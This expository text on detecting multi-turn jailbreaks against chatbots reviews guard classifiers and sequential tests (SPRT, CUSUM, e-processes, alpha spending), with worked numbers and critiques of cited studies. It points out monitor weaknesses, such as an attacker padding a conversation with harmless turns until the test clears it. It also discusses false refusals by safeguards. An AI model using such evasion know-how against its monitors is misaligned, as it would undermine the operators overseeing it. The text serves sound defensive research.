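Some classifiers do worse when they see more of the conversation. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations, giving the models either the entire conversation or only its last five turns. They measured F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct.

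| Model | F1, whole conversation | F1, last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Flagging every conversation in this test would give an F1 of 0.34, and Llama Guard 4 with the full history scored not far above that. In the Conf-Guard tests, Llama Guard 3 likewise did worse with history than without it. Albrethsen and colleagues think harmless material dilutes the signal as conversations get longer.

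The median attack had seven turns and the median harmless conversation had four, so a five-turn window contains most of a typical attack and all of a typical harmless conversation. The table therefore compares most of the history with all of it, and it doesn't support scoring each message alone. Qwen3Guard is a poor detector here, although a different version was excellent on the human-written set of Mishra and colleagues, so results on one collection of attacks are a weak guide to results on another.

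Evidence from another field points the other way. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a multi-turn safety system and found no significant difference in performance between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18. Length may still have had an effect, but there was no obvious decline. The system detected risk more reliably per conversation than per turn, mainly because it and the human annotators often placed the start of the risk at different turns. This hardly matters for a retrospective review, but detecting risk two turns late is too late for a safeguard that has to act before the harmful reply.

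### Carrying a state forward

DeepContext avoids rereading the transcript by keeping a numerical summary of the conversation. At each turn, one network converts the user's message into a vector, and a second, recurrent network combines this vector with its state from the previous turn. A classifier then uses both the updated state and the latest message's vector, so that earlier messages don't mask a blatant request. One update takes 19 milliseconds, compared with 43 to 125 milliseconds for the three dedicated guard models in the table.

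Albrethsen and colleagues, who work for the company Highflame, report an F1 of 0.84, with 83% of attacks caught and 86% of flags correct. Those figures imply about 28 false alarms among the 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were an attack, roughly 1 flag in 44 would be correct. The state may well help, but the test doesn't isolate its effect, because DeepContext was also trained on different samples from several of the collections that supplied the test conversations.

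CRA-Net also carries a state, and has only about 52,000 parameters. Its inputs include how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, how much sensitive information the monitored model has disclosed, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. It reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the original synthetic benchmark. Its AUROC fell to 0.829 after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the templates, so part of the first result came from memorised phrasing. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both versions.

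The harder test uses a type of attack the detector has never seen. When Mishra and colleagues left each of three attack types out of the training data in turn, CRA-Net scored 1.000 on wearing down refusals, 0.447 on split-up procedures and 0.000 on gathering facts about a person. A score of zero means it ranked every harmless conversation above every attack. The harmless conversations in that test were about famous people such as Marie Curie, whose names and places raised the measure of disclosed information more than the fictional targets did. Training on four other types raised the average, but split-up procedures stayed below chance. Anthropic's self-assessment showed only a small loss for missing categories, so the comparison favours general-purpose readers over small states built from chosen features.

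Mishra and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on harmless traffic instead of on attacks. For the variant, they report that a threshold of 0.492 gives no false alarms on 1,000 ShareGPT chats and catches every attack in the benchmark's test set. At 0.476, they report alarms on every ShareGPT chat but only 90% of attacks. Raising a threshold can't catch more attacks on the same data, so these catch rates can't both be right. A small change in traffic could also make the safeguard fail, since a difference of only 0.016 in the threshold separates no false alarms from an alarm on every harmless chat.

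Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine rereading with a state. At each turn, one prompt rates the latest message from 1 to 5, another judges the history, and a third may judge whether the last reply could help an attacker. If R is the rating of the latest message and H combines the two other judgments from the previous turn, the risk score is

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · H.

The history gets full weight when the latest message looks harmless (R = 1), half weight when R = 3, and no weight when R = 5, because the message is then alarming enough on its own. THRD adds a penalty if the score rises over three consecutive turns, though the formula as written also counts a flat score as rising. A medium score leads to a constrained answer and a high score to a refusal. After one refusal, the system refuses every later turn.

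THRD cut the success rate of two automated multi-turn attacks on two small open models from between 73% and 100% to between 0.2% and 4.0%. Two defences designed for single messages let through up to 67% and 86% of attacks. But Ma and colleagues applied those defences separately at each turn, so an attacker who met a refusal could try again. THRD ends the attempt at the first refusal, which greatly lowers the success rate even with the same classifier, as in the earlier example of 20 harmful requests. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from reading the conversation history.

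The permanent refusal also makes false alarms more harmful. On XSTest, a set of harmless single prompts that resemble harmful ones, THRD raised the refusal rate by 2.8 percentage points on both models. If THRD wrongly refused 2.8% of such prompts independently, a harmless user who sent five of them in one conversation would have a 13% chance of triggering the permanent refusal.

### When length gives the answer away

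A detector that reads whole conversations can pick up on their length, which is often enough to get a perfect score. In the version of CoSafe that Mishra and colleagues examined, all 750 gradual attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 other conversations have one, so counting turns gives an AUROC of 1.0. Many of the "negative" conversations are themselves direct attacks.

A simple weighted average of CRA-Net's three main signals also reached an AUROC of 0.9999 on CoSafe. When Mishra and colleagues compared the same attacks with harmless three-turn chats from ShareGPT, the AUROC fell to 0.083, far below chance. People in ordinary chats change the subject a lot, and the average counted this as drift. At the threshold from CoSafe, the average flagged all 120 harmless chats in one sample.

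Length can also have the opposite effect, making shorter conversations look riskier. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to predict which attacks would succeed from a conversation's path through a space of word or meaning vectors. They generated 7,525 attacks, each with a limit of eight turns. Their classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991 because successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones used all eight. Removing the number of turns from the inputs made no difference, because the classifiers then relied on the total length of the path, which grows with every turn.

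Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to six. The AUROC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.70. Some signal remained, but most of the original result had come from conversation length. Dropping the shorter conversations also removed attacks that had succeeded quickly, so the success rate fell from 69.6% to 21.9%. Ozmen and Majumdar advise researchers to report results with and without equal lengths and to treat the gap as a measure of how much length affects the result.

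On the same six-turn conversations, *PsychoPass* reports an AUROC of only 0.575 for Llama Guard 4, and 0.522 after five turns. These low scores add little to the evidence against reading transcripts, because every conversation in the set is an attack. A guard that correctly flagged all of them would score 0.5.

A fair test of detection therefore needs malicious and harmless conversations with the same spread of lengths, preferably from the same source and on the same subjects. If the subjects differ, a detector can succeed by recognising the topic, and it will wrongly flag nurses and security engineers. Labels must also be consistent. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets count any attempt as an attack, while others count only successful ones. A detector trained on the second kind learns partly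 to predict how well the model resists attacks.

The test should also score each conversation as it unfolds, because a detector given the finished transcript can see the harmful reply it was supposed to prevent. To measure false alarms, researchers need harmless conversations at their natural lengths. Longer conversations give the safeguard more chances to raise a false alarm, and using conversations of equal length would hide this.

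### Checking the transcript at every turn

A transcript monitor that runs at every turn is a repeated test, however accurate it is. As with a message-level filter, a 1% false-alarm rate per check can grow to as much as 20% over 20 turns. The total may stay well below that, because each transcript contains the previous one and neighbouring scores will often be close. But any new turn can push a harmless conversation over the threshold, for example when a novelist's questions about poisons together start to look like a plan. Self-assessment runs after every reply, so it matters a lot whether the 1% applies to each assessment or to each conversation.

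If sₜ is the transcript score at turn t and τ is the threshold, the false-alarm rate over T turns is the probability that the highest score reaches the threshold:

P(max(s₁, …, s_T) ≥ τ | harmless).

An operator can record the highest score in each of many harmless conversations and set τ so that only 1% of them reach it. This gives an estimated error rate per conversation without keeping a running total of evidence. The estimate holds only for conversations like those in the sample, including in length. The highest score so far can rise as a conversation continues but never fall, so if 1% of harmless conversations reach τ within 20 turns, the share that reach it within 200 could be much higher.

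## Accumulating evidence from turn to turn

A safeguard that adds up evidence across turns needs a rule for how much each turn counts and a threshold for acting. Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) provides both for conversations that are either harmless or malicious from start to finish. CUSUM suits conversations that turn malicious partway through, and e-processes limit false alarms however long a conversation lasts. Dialogue often fails to meet the conditions on which these guarantees depend.

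### The sequential probability ratio test

The SPRT weighs two hypotheses: that the conversation is harmless and that it is an attack. Let xₜ be what the safeguard observes at turn t, such as a flag from a filter. If xₜ has probability p₁(xₜ) in an attack and p₀(xₜ) in a harmless conversation, the turn contributes the logarithm of its likelihood ratio:

Zₜ = ln(p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)).

The running total is Lₜ = Z₁ + … + Zₜ. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the ratios, so if the turns are independent, Lₜ is the log-likelihood ratio of the whole conversation so far. After each turn, the test does one of three things:

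- If Lₜ is at least ln((1 − β)/α), it raises an alarm.
- If Lₜ is at most ln(β/(1 − α)), it clears the conversation.
- Otherwise it waits for another turn.

Here α is the probability of an alarm in a harmless conversation, and β is the probability of clearing an attack.

To see where the boundaries come from, suppose the test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches A. Every sequence of turns that ends in an alarm is then at least A times as probable in an attack as in a harmless conversation. Together, these sequences have probability 1 − β in an attack and α in a harmless conversation, so 1 − β ≥ Aα, and A can be at most (1 − β)/α. The same reasoning about sequences that end in clearance gives an inequality for the lower boundary. Wald treated both inequalities as equalities, which is only approximately right because the total usually jumps a little past a boundary instead of landing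 on it.

With α = 1% and β = 10%, the boundaries are ln 90 = 4.50 and ln 0.101 = −2.29. Suppose a weak filter flags 30% of attack turns and 10% of harmless ones. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 3 and adds ln 3 = 1.099 to the running total. A turn without a flag has a ratio of 0.7/0.9 and subtracts 0.251. During an attack, the total rises by an average of 0.3 × 1.099 − 0.7 × 0.251 = 0.154 per turn. The total averages about 0.9 × 4.50 − 0.1 × 2.29 = 3.82 when the test stops, so the test takes an average of about 3.82/0.154, or 25 turns, to reach a decision. With a stronger filter that flags 50% of attack turns and 5% of harmless ones, it takes about 5.

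| Filter | Attack turns flagged | Harmless turns flagged | Average turns to resolve an attack | Seven-turn attacks that trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 10% | 24.9 | 3% |
| Strong | 50% | 5% | 4.6 | 67% |

The averages use Wald's approximation. An exact calculation for the strong filter gives nearly 6 turns, because of the jumps past the boundary.

Weak signals can therefore raise the alarm too late. The median attack in the DeepContext test had seven turns, and with the weak filter, even an attack flagged at every turn takes five turns to reach the boundary. β doesn't account for this delay. If a user obtains harmful instructions at turn 6 and the alarm comes at turn 25, the SPRT has classified the conversation correctly, but too late for the operator to stop the attack.

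A different stopping rule wouldn't shorten the wait much. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, for independent observations, no test with the same two error rates as Wald's sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, derive a related limit for systems that decide when a language model's answers are reliable enough to release. The average wait grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the margin between the model's error rate and the permitted one. The two filters above roughly fit this pattern. Their flag rates differ by 20 and 45 percentage points between attacks and harmless conversations, and (45/20)² is about 5, close to the ratio between their waiting times. A stricter limit on false alarms has a smaller effect. Cutting α from 1% to 0.1% lengthens the wait from 25 turns to 38 with the weak filter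 and from about 5 to 7 with the strong one.

If conversations last long enough for the test to finish, the SPRT performs much better than separate decisions on each turn. With 10 attacks among 10,000 conversations, it would catch 9 and interrupt about 100 harmless users, so about 1 alarm in 12 would be correct. With the earlier filter, which had a 1% false-alarm rate per turn, only 1 alarm in 180 was correct over 20 turns.

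The lower boundary is a problem in dialogue, though, because an attacker could send harmless messages until the test clears the conversation and stops. That takes ten turns without a flag with the weak filter and four with the strong one. An operator can remove the lower boundary, but then harmless turns push the total below zero. After 50 harmless turns, the weak filter's total averages −5.8. An attack that starts at that point has to raise it by 10.3 instead of 4.5, which takes about 67 turns instead of 29.

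### CUSUM and conversations that change

CUSUM removes the deficit by never letting the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ), with S₀ = 0.

CUSUM raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a boundary h. As *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains, Sₜ equals the largest sum of evidence over all possible starting points. If an attack begins at turn 51, CUSUM can count the evidence from that turn onwards and exclude the 50 harmless turns before it, without being given the starting turn.

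CUSUM also minimizes the worst-case average detection delay among all rules that run for at least a chosen number of turns, on average, before a false alarm in harmless traffic. The worst case is taken over every possible starting point of the attack and everything that could have come before it. The result assumes independent turns and known distributions before and after the change.

The false-alarm requirement in that result is an average time until a false alarm, called the average run length, rather than the probability of ever having one, because the running total has a floor at zero. In a harmless conversation, the total keeps returning to zero and starting again, and each new start has a small chance of reaching the boundary. If the conversation goes on forever, a false alarm is practically certain. In an SPRT without a lower boundary, the total sinks further and further during a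 harmless conversation, so later turns become less and less likely to cause an alarm.

CUSUM still limits the probability of a false alarm over a fixed number of turns. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that classic CUSUM belongs to a general class of procedures called e-detectors. For this class, a boundary of h = ln A guarantees an average run length of at least A turns. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give the corresponding bound on the probability of a false alarm within m turns:

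P(false alarm within m turns) ≤ m/A.

With the SPRT's upper boundary of ln 90, the false-alarm rate over a 20-turn conversation is at most 22%. To keep that rate to at most 1%, the operator needs A = 2,000, or h = 7.60. An alarm then takes an average of about 49 turns with the weak filter and 9 with the strong one. Over 200 turns, the same boundary guarantees only a rate of at most 10%. The true false-alarm rates may be well below these limits.

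Saha and Ramdas also construct a version that limits the total false-alarm probability over an unlimited conversation. It gives each possible starting turn a weight, with the weights summing to at most 1, much like a spending schedule. Later starting turns get smaller weights and so need more evidence, and the extra amount grows roughly with the logarithm of the starting turn. With the weights they suggest and α = 1%, the test must accumulate about 13.2 units of log-evidence, instead of 4.6, to flag an attack that begins at turn 100, which would take the strong filter about 16 turns.

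### Betting against a harmless conversation

E-processes offer another way to limit the total probability, and they are easiest to understand through betting. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it at every step against the null hypothesis. Each bet must be fair, meaning the bettor can't expect to gain if the null hypothesis is true.

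For the weak filter, a fair bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by 3 after a flag and by 7/9 after a turn without one. In a harmless conversation, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bettor breaks even on average. In an attack, it is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 7/9 = 1.44, so wealth tends to grow. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios from the SPRT, so the bettor's wealth is the likelihood ratio of the conversation. Other fair bets also work. An e-process can be any running measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, no matter when one stops.

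Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on false alarms. If the conversation is harmless, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If the bettor quits on reaching 100, the average final wealth is at least 100 times the probability of getting there. A fair game can't produce an average above 1, so that probability is at most 1%. This limit holds for any number of turns, so the operator can check after every turn and let the conversation run as long as the user likes. For α = 1%, the boundary on the logarithmic scale is ln 100 = 4.61, slightly above the SPRT's 4.50, and no lower boundary is needed.

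The guarantee is often stricter than necessary for short conversations. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, calculate how much of the allowance goes unused. If b is the alarm boundary and N the number of turns,

1 = b · P(false alarm by turn N) + V + D + R.

V is the average amount by which wealth overshoots the boundary, counting zero when there is no alarm. D is the expected loss from bets that are worse than fair. R is the average wealth at turn N, counting zero if there has been an alarm. For the strong filter with b = 100 and N = 7, V is 0.245, D is 0 and R is 0.328. The remaining term, b times the actual false-alarm probability, is 0.427, so that probability is 0.43%, less than half of the permitted 1%. When wealth is a likelihood ratio, R also equals the share of attacks that haven't triggered an alarm by turn N, which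 here is 33%. An operator who ends every conversation at turn 7 could lower the boundary and catch more attacks, but the guarantee would then cover only the first seven turns.

Betting also helps when the operator doesn't know the harmless flag rate exactly. Kurečka and colleagues design bets that stay fair for a whole range of possible models. Suppose the weak filter's harmless flag rate could be anything up to 15%. A bet that multiplies wealth by 2 after a flag and by 0.82 otherwise is fair for every rate in that range. But wealth grows less than half as fast during an attack, and the average wait for an alarm rises from about 30 turns to 64.

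A bettor who loses money during a long harmless opening faces the same deficit as the SPRT. *E-detectors* (2022) solves this by starting a new e-process at every turn and taking either the maximum or the sum of them all. The method controls the average run length even when the turns are not independent. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) credits the method with the first such guarantee for many problems in which the data don't follow a standard formula.

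### SafeDream

Yan and colleagues apply CUSUM to attacks on chatbots, with the aim of raising an alarm before the model gives harmful help. Their system reads the internal activations of an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it processes the conversation up to the user's latest message. It condenses these into 69 numbers, five of which track directions associated with refusal. A small network converts the numbers into a risk score rₜ between 0 and 1, and CUSUM accumulates its log-odds above a baseline:

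Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + ln(rₜ/(1 − rₜ)) − κ).

The baseline κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. If Gₜ reaches the boundary, SafeDream raises an alarm. If Gₜ is close to the boundary, SafeDream simulates what might happen next.

A network of 1.2 million parameters predicts how the 69 numbers would change after further messages. SafeDream uses it to simulate sixteen three-turn futures, eight with messages taken at random from known attacks and eight with messages from harmless conversations. If the CUSUM total ends much higher on average in the attack futures, SafeDream raises the alarm early. The reasoning is that further attack messages will push a vulnerable conversation towards harm but have little effect on a safe one. However, this comparison measures how easily someone could exploit the conversation, and a harmless user's conversation might also be easy to exploit.

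Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream on three benchmarks. For each attack, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising topic or length. Three classifiers labelled each reply, and an attack counted as successful at the first turn where at least two labelled the reply harmful. The lead is the number of turns from the alarm to that point. The table compares SafeDream with TARS, which retrains the model itself and has the longest lead of the competing methods.

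| Benchmark | SafeDream: lead in turns | SafeDream: false positives | TARS: lead in turns | TARS: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 1.11 | 7.9% | 0.38 | 5.9% |
| SafeDialBench | 1.20 | 6.6% | 0.55 | 5.7% |
| SafeMTData | 1.06 | 8.0% | 0.31 | 4.2% |

A warning more than a turn ahead would be early enough to prevent the harmful reply, but that lead is an average, so it doesn't show how many attacks SafeDream caught in time. The lead also depends on how a successful attack is defined. If one classifier's verdict is enough to call a reply harmful, the alarm on XGuard-Train comes, on average, 1.53 turns after the first such reply. The reported false-positive rates may also be too low, because Yan and colleagues regenerated every harmless conversation in which any classifier flagged a turn. This removed much of the ambiguous material that causes false alarms in practice.

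They also removed parts of the system in turn and repeated the test on XGuard-Train:

| Version | Attacks caught | False positives | Lead in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| With attack futures only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that CUSUM suppresses false alarms, and it does cut them by almost half. But the version without CUSUM also catches more attacks, and earlier, as one would expect from a lower threshold. To find out whether accumulation itself helps, they would have to compare both versions at the same false-positive rate.

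Removing the simulated futures from SafeDream raised false positives from 7.9% to 10.2%. This is odd because, under SafeDream's decision rule, the simulation can add alarms but never cancel one, so removing it should reduce false positives. The risk scores themselves probably changed, since the scoring network trains partly on simulated futures.

SafeDream's increments are not true log-likelihood ratios, which affects what its boundary can guarantee. A true log-likelihood ratio has a negative average in harmless conversations (−0.116 per turn with the weak filter, for example), and this keeps pulling the total back to zero. SafeDream subtracts the average harmless log-odds, so its increments average zero in harmless conversations. With nothing pulling it down, the total tends to rise from its floor roughly with the square root of the number of turns. Conversations in XGuard-Train average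 about five turns, and the false-positive rate could be much higher over 50. The network also learns to predict whether the current reply will be harmful, not whether the conversation is an attack.

The system needs access to the model's activations, and moving it to another family of models means finding the refusal directions again and retraining. Yan and colleagues tested only one model and note that unfamiliar types of attack might also require retraining.

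### When the stated error rate is wrong

The SPRT calculations assume that every harmless conversation triggers the filter at the same rate. Suppose a third of harmless users, perhaps nurses, trigger the weak filter on 30% of their turns, while the other two-thirds never do. The average is still 10%, so the operator's data would seem to fit the model. But the nurses' flags look exactly like attackers' flags, and the test raises an alarm for about 90% of the nurses. The false-alarm rate per conversation is then about 30%, rather than the 1% the operator intended.

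The error comes from treating the turns as independent. A harmless user who triggers one flag must be a nurse, and further flags are as likely from a nurse as from an attacker. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore 3 for a conversation with any number of flags. A test that modelled the dependence would restore the false-alarm rate, but it would never raise an alarm and so would miss every attacker. Catching attackers requires a score that can tell them from nurses.

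Some e-processes don't require a model of the full distribution. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) uses one to decide when a model can stop reasoning about a problem. Each step multiplies the wealth by 1 + λₜφₜ, where φₜ is a signal between −1 and 1 and λₜ is the size of the bet, fixed before the signal arrives. If φₜ averages zero or less given everything that came before, the average multiplier is at most 1, and Ville's inequality applies even when the steps depend on one another.

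For dialogue, φₜ could be a risk score minus a ceiling that harmless conversations should not exceed on average. But this guarantee covers only the signal, not the real outcome, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge for their own system. For example, a nurse's conversation would violate the null hypothesis if its scores stayed above the ceiling, even if the nurse did nothing wrong.

Calibrated scores don't control the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless conversations that ever trigger an alarm. A score is calibrated if, among all the conversations given a 70% probability of malice, 70% are malicious. Calibration therefore describes how often an alarm is correct.

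*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of deciding when to stop AI agents that answer questions in several steps. A false alarm means stopping an agent that would have succeeded. On one set of questions, where the permitted false-alarm rate was 40%, stopping agents whenever their raw scores crossed a threshold gave a rate of 60%. Using estimated likelihood ratios with a boundary based on Ville's inequality gave 41%, probably slightly over the limit because of errors in the estimates. *E-valuator* instead sets the boundary from the highest ratio each successful run reached, which gave a rate of 31% and still caught 78% of failures. The guarantee then depends on having enough past successful runs, at least 230 for a 1% limit with 90% confidence.

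A correct boundary is of little use unless attack turns score higher on average than harmless turns. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited jailbreak defences and found that a CUSUM monitor flagged about the same small share of successful attacks as of clean conversations.

### Counting the same clue twice

Adding scores as above also requires each score to cover only new evidence, but a classifier that rereads the whole transcript counts earlier evidence again at every turn. If one odd question has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the next four turns reveal nothing, adding the classifier's five log-likelihood ratios gives a combined ratio of 3⁵ = 243 instead of 3, so a single weak clue takes the total well past the boundary of 100.

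Sadhuka and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show how to avoid this:

LR(history) = [P(attack | history) / P(harmless | history)] × [P(harmless) / P(attack)].

The first factor is the odds of an attack that a classifier assigns after seeing the history, and the second removes the base rate of attacks in the training data. If half of the training conversations were attacks, a score of 0.75 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3. This ratio is already cumulative, so the safeguard can compare it directly with the boundary. *E-valuator* uses this method, training a separate classifier for each step on all the scores up to that point, which also lets it learn how the scores depend on one another.

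An operator can use CUSUM to keep a long harmless opening from offsetting later evidence of harm. Its inputs are the turn-to-turn changes in the logarithm of this ratio. If Lₜ is the logarithm of the cumulative ratio at turn t, the new evidence is Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁, and the CUSUM total is Lₜ minus its lowest value so far, including the starting value of zero.

SafeDream adds scores that may overlap in this way, because the activations behind every score come from the whole conversation so far. Yan and colleagues don't measure the overlap, which might be small if the activations mostly reflect the latest message. Double counting rules out calculating a boundary from Wald's formulas or Ville's inequality, but it doesn't invalidate the false-positive rates they measured, since those include its effects. The problem could get worse in longer conversations, where an old clue can be counted again on more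 turns.

A further statistical test may add little if a transcript score already contains the accumulated evidence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of *E-valuator* with a rule that raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a fixed threshold. In the test conversations, people tried over multiple turns to get harmful answers from a model. Llama Guard reread the dialogue after each turn, and every method used its scores. All the methods kept false alarms within the chosen limits. One version of *E-valuator* caught the most attacks, but the fixed thresholds raised their alarms earlier. Every method caught fewer than 80% of the attacks, which Schirmer and colleagues attribute to the quality of Llama Guard's scores.

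The difference in speed is hard to interpret because Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the failures that each method catches. A method that also catches difficult cases late in the conversation will therefore look slower. Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite difference on mathematical problems, where *E-valuator* stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average and the competing methods took at least 6.8.

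*E-valuator* limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee a limit on missed attacks. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that an operator could swap the two hypotheses to limit misses instead. An operator using a fixed threshold can also choose which error to limit, by calibrating on past harmless conversations to limit false alarms or on past attacks to limit misses.

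## Spending a fixed false-alarm allowance over the turns

The tests in the previous section compare the evidence with the same boundary at every turn. With alpha spending, clinical statisticians divide the false-alarm allowance α among their looks at the data, and the boundary can change from one look to the next. A chatbot operator could divide a 1% allowance between the early and late turns of a conversation in the same way, although a conversation, unlike a clinical trial, has no planned end.

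### Testing the same data again and again

In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the classic analysis of repeated tests on accumulating trial data. The table shows how often such tests find a difference between two equally good treatments. It includes the figures Pocock gives, the rates for independent data, and the simplest correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests.

| Tests at the 5% level | False positives, accumulating data | False positives, independent data | Level per test that restores 5% | 5% divided by the number of tests |
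|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% | 2.94% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% | 1.58% | 1% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% | 1.06% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% | 0.75% | 0.25% |

Because the tests share data, the false-alarm rate rises more slowly than it would with independent data. It still reaches 53% after 1,000 tests, and a researcher who never stops testing is certain to find a difference eventually, even if none exists.

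Dividing α equally among the looks is called a Bonferroni correction. The earlier filter, with a 0.05% false-alarm rate on each of 20 turns, was an example. The correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate within α however the looks are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But it sets a stricter threshold than necessary. With 20 looks and an α of 5%, Bonferroni allows a false-alarm rate of 0.25% per look when 0.75% would be low enough.

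Trial statisticians avoid this loss by using the correlation between looks. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (Danzer, Rufibach and colleagues, 2025) does this for cancer trials that test both survival and disease progression. In its simulations, the method recovered about two thirds of the statistical power that the survival test loses under a Bonferroni correction.

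### Fixed schedules and spending functions

To use the correlation, statisticians express the evidence at each look as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the result exceeds what the null hypothesis predicts. If each new group of patients contributes a z-score Xⱼ, the score at look k is

Zₖ = (X₁ + … + Xₖ)/√k.

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that starts high and falls, c·√(K/k) at look k out of K. In both cases, the statistician chooses the constant to make the total false-positive rate α. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give the values for five looks and a two-sided rate of 5%. Pocock's boundary is 2.41 throughout, while O'Brien and Fleming's falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. A single test would need 1.96, so the early looks in an O'Brien–Fleming trial raise the final threshold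 only slightly.

Both methods require the number of looks to be set in advance, which caused trouble in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial. The trial gave 3,837 patients either propranolol or a placebo and planned seven looks with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. At the sixth look the statistic was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early. The monitoring board had scheduled its meetings by date rather than after equal numbers of deaths, and critics asked what the boundaries would have meant if the board had added a meeting.

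Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, solved this by fixing the rate of spending instead of the number of looks. Let t be the fraction of the planned information collected so far, such as the number of patients observed divided by the target. A spending function α\*(t) rises from 0 at t = 0 to α at t = 1, and the boundary at look k has to satisfy

P(first crossing at look k | null hypothesis) = α\*(tₖ) − α\*(tₖ₋₁).

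This calculation uses only past and present looks, so the board can add a meeting without recalculating anything it has already done. These are the usual functions, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z_{α/2} is the value that a normal variable exceeds with probability α/2:

- Pocock-type: α\*(t) = α · ln(1 + (e − 1)t)
- O'Brien–Fleming-type: α\*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z_{α/2}/√t)
- Linear: α\*(t) = αt

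The Pocock-type function spends 62% of the allowance by the halfway point. This makes early stopping easier but requires a fairly large critical value at the end (Zhu and Hu, 2010, *Sequential Monitoring of Response-Adaptive Randomized Clinical Trials*). The O'Brien–Fleming type saves nearly all of the allowance for later.

### Watching for harm after approval

The closest existing practice to a chatbot safeguard is probably the monitoring of vaccines after approval, since both look for harm, whereas most trials look for a benefit. Shi and Luo (2021), in *Online Causal Inference with Application to Near Real-Time Post-Market Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, explain that trials before approval are often too small to reveal rare side effects. US agencies therefore monitor routine health records. The Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel system covers about 193 million patients, and the Centers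 for Disease Control and Prevention runs the Vaccine Safety Datalink. Analysts test for a raised rate of side effects as records arrive, either continuously or in groups, using a stopping rule they set in advance.

When a vaccine is monitored for a side effect, the null hypothesis is that the vaccine doesn't cause it, much as the null hypothesis for a safeguard is that the conversation is harmless. In both cases, detecting a problem late can allow more harm, which is a reason to spend some of the allowance early. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs for irregular heartbeat, used a spending function that spent more of the allowance early than O'Brien and Fleming's. The trial stopped because the drugs were doing harm, with less than 10% of the expected events observed.

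Vaccine monitoring also has to separate the effect of the vaccine from differences between the people who get it. Shi and Luo note that analysts can often only compare people within broad groups, because privacy rules limit the data. An AI safeguard has the same difficulty separating signs of risk in a conversation from differences between users, such as whether the user is a nurse.

Vaccine analysts run a few long tests, each on a great many people, and a false signal leads to an unnecessary investigation. A chatbot operator instead runs a separate short test on every conversation. With a million harmless conversations a day, a 1% allowance permits 10,000 daily false alarms, no matter how the operator spreads it over the turns.

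### A 20-turn conversation with four looks

To apply the method to dialogue, an operator first has to define the null hypothesis, which here is that the conversation is harmless from start to finish. The definition should include harmless conversations about dangerous subjects, because the false-alarm rate will hold only for the kinds of conversation the definition covers.

Suppose the safeguard scores the new evidence in each block of five turns, then converts each score to a z-score by subtracting the average score for harmless conversations and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. The formula for Zₖ combines the z-scores. The operator checks Zₖ after turns 5, 10, 15 and 20 and sets the total α at 1%.

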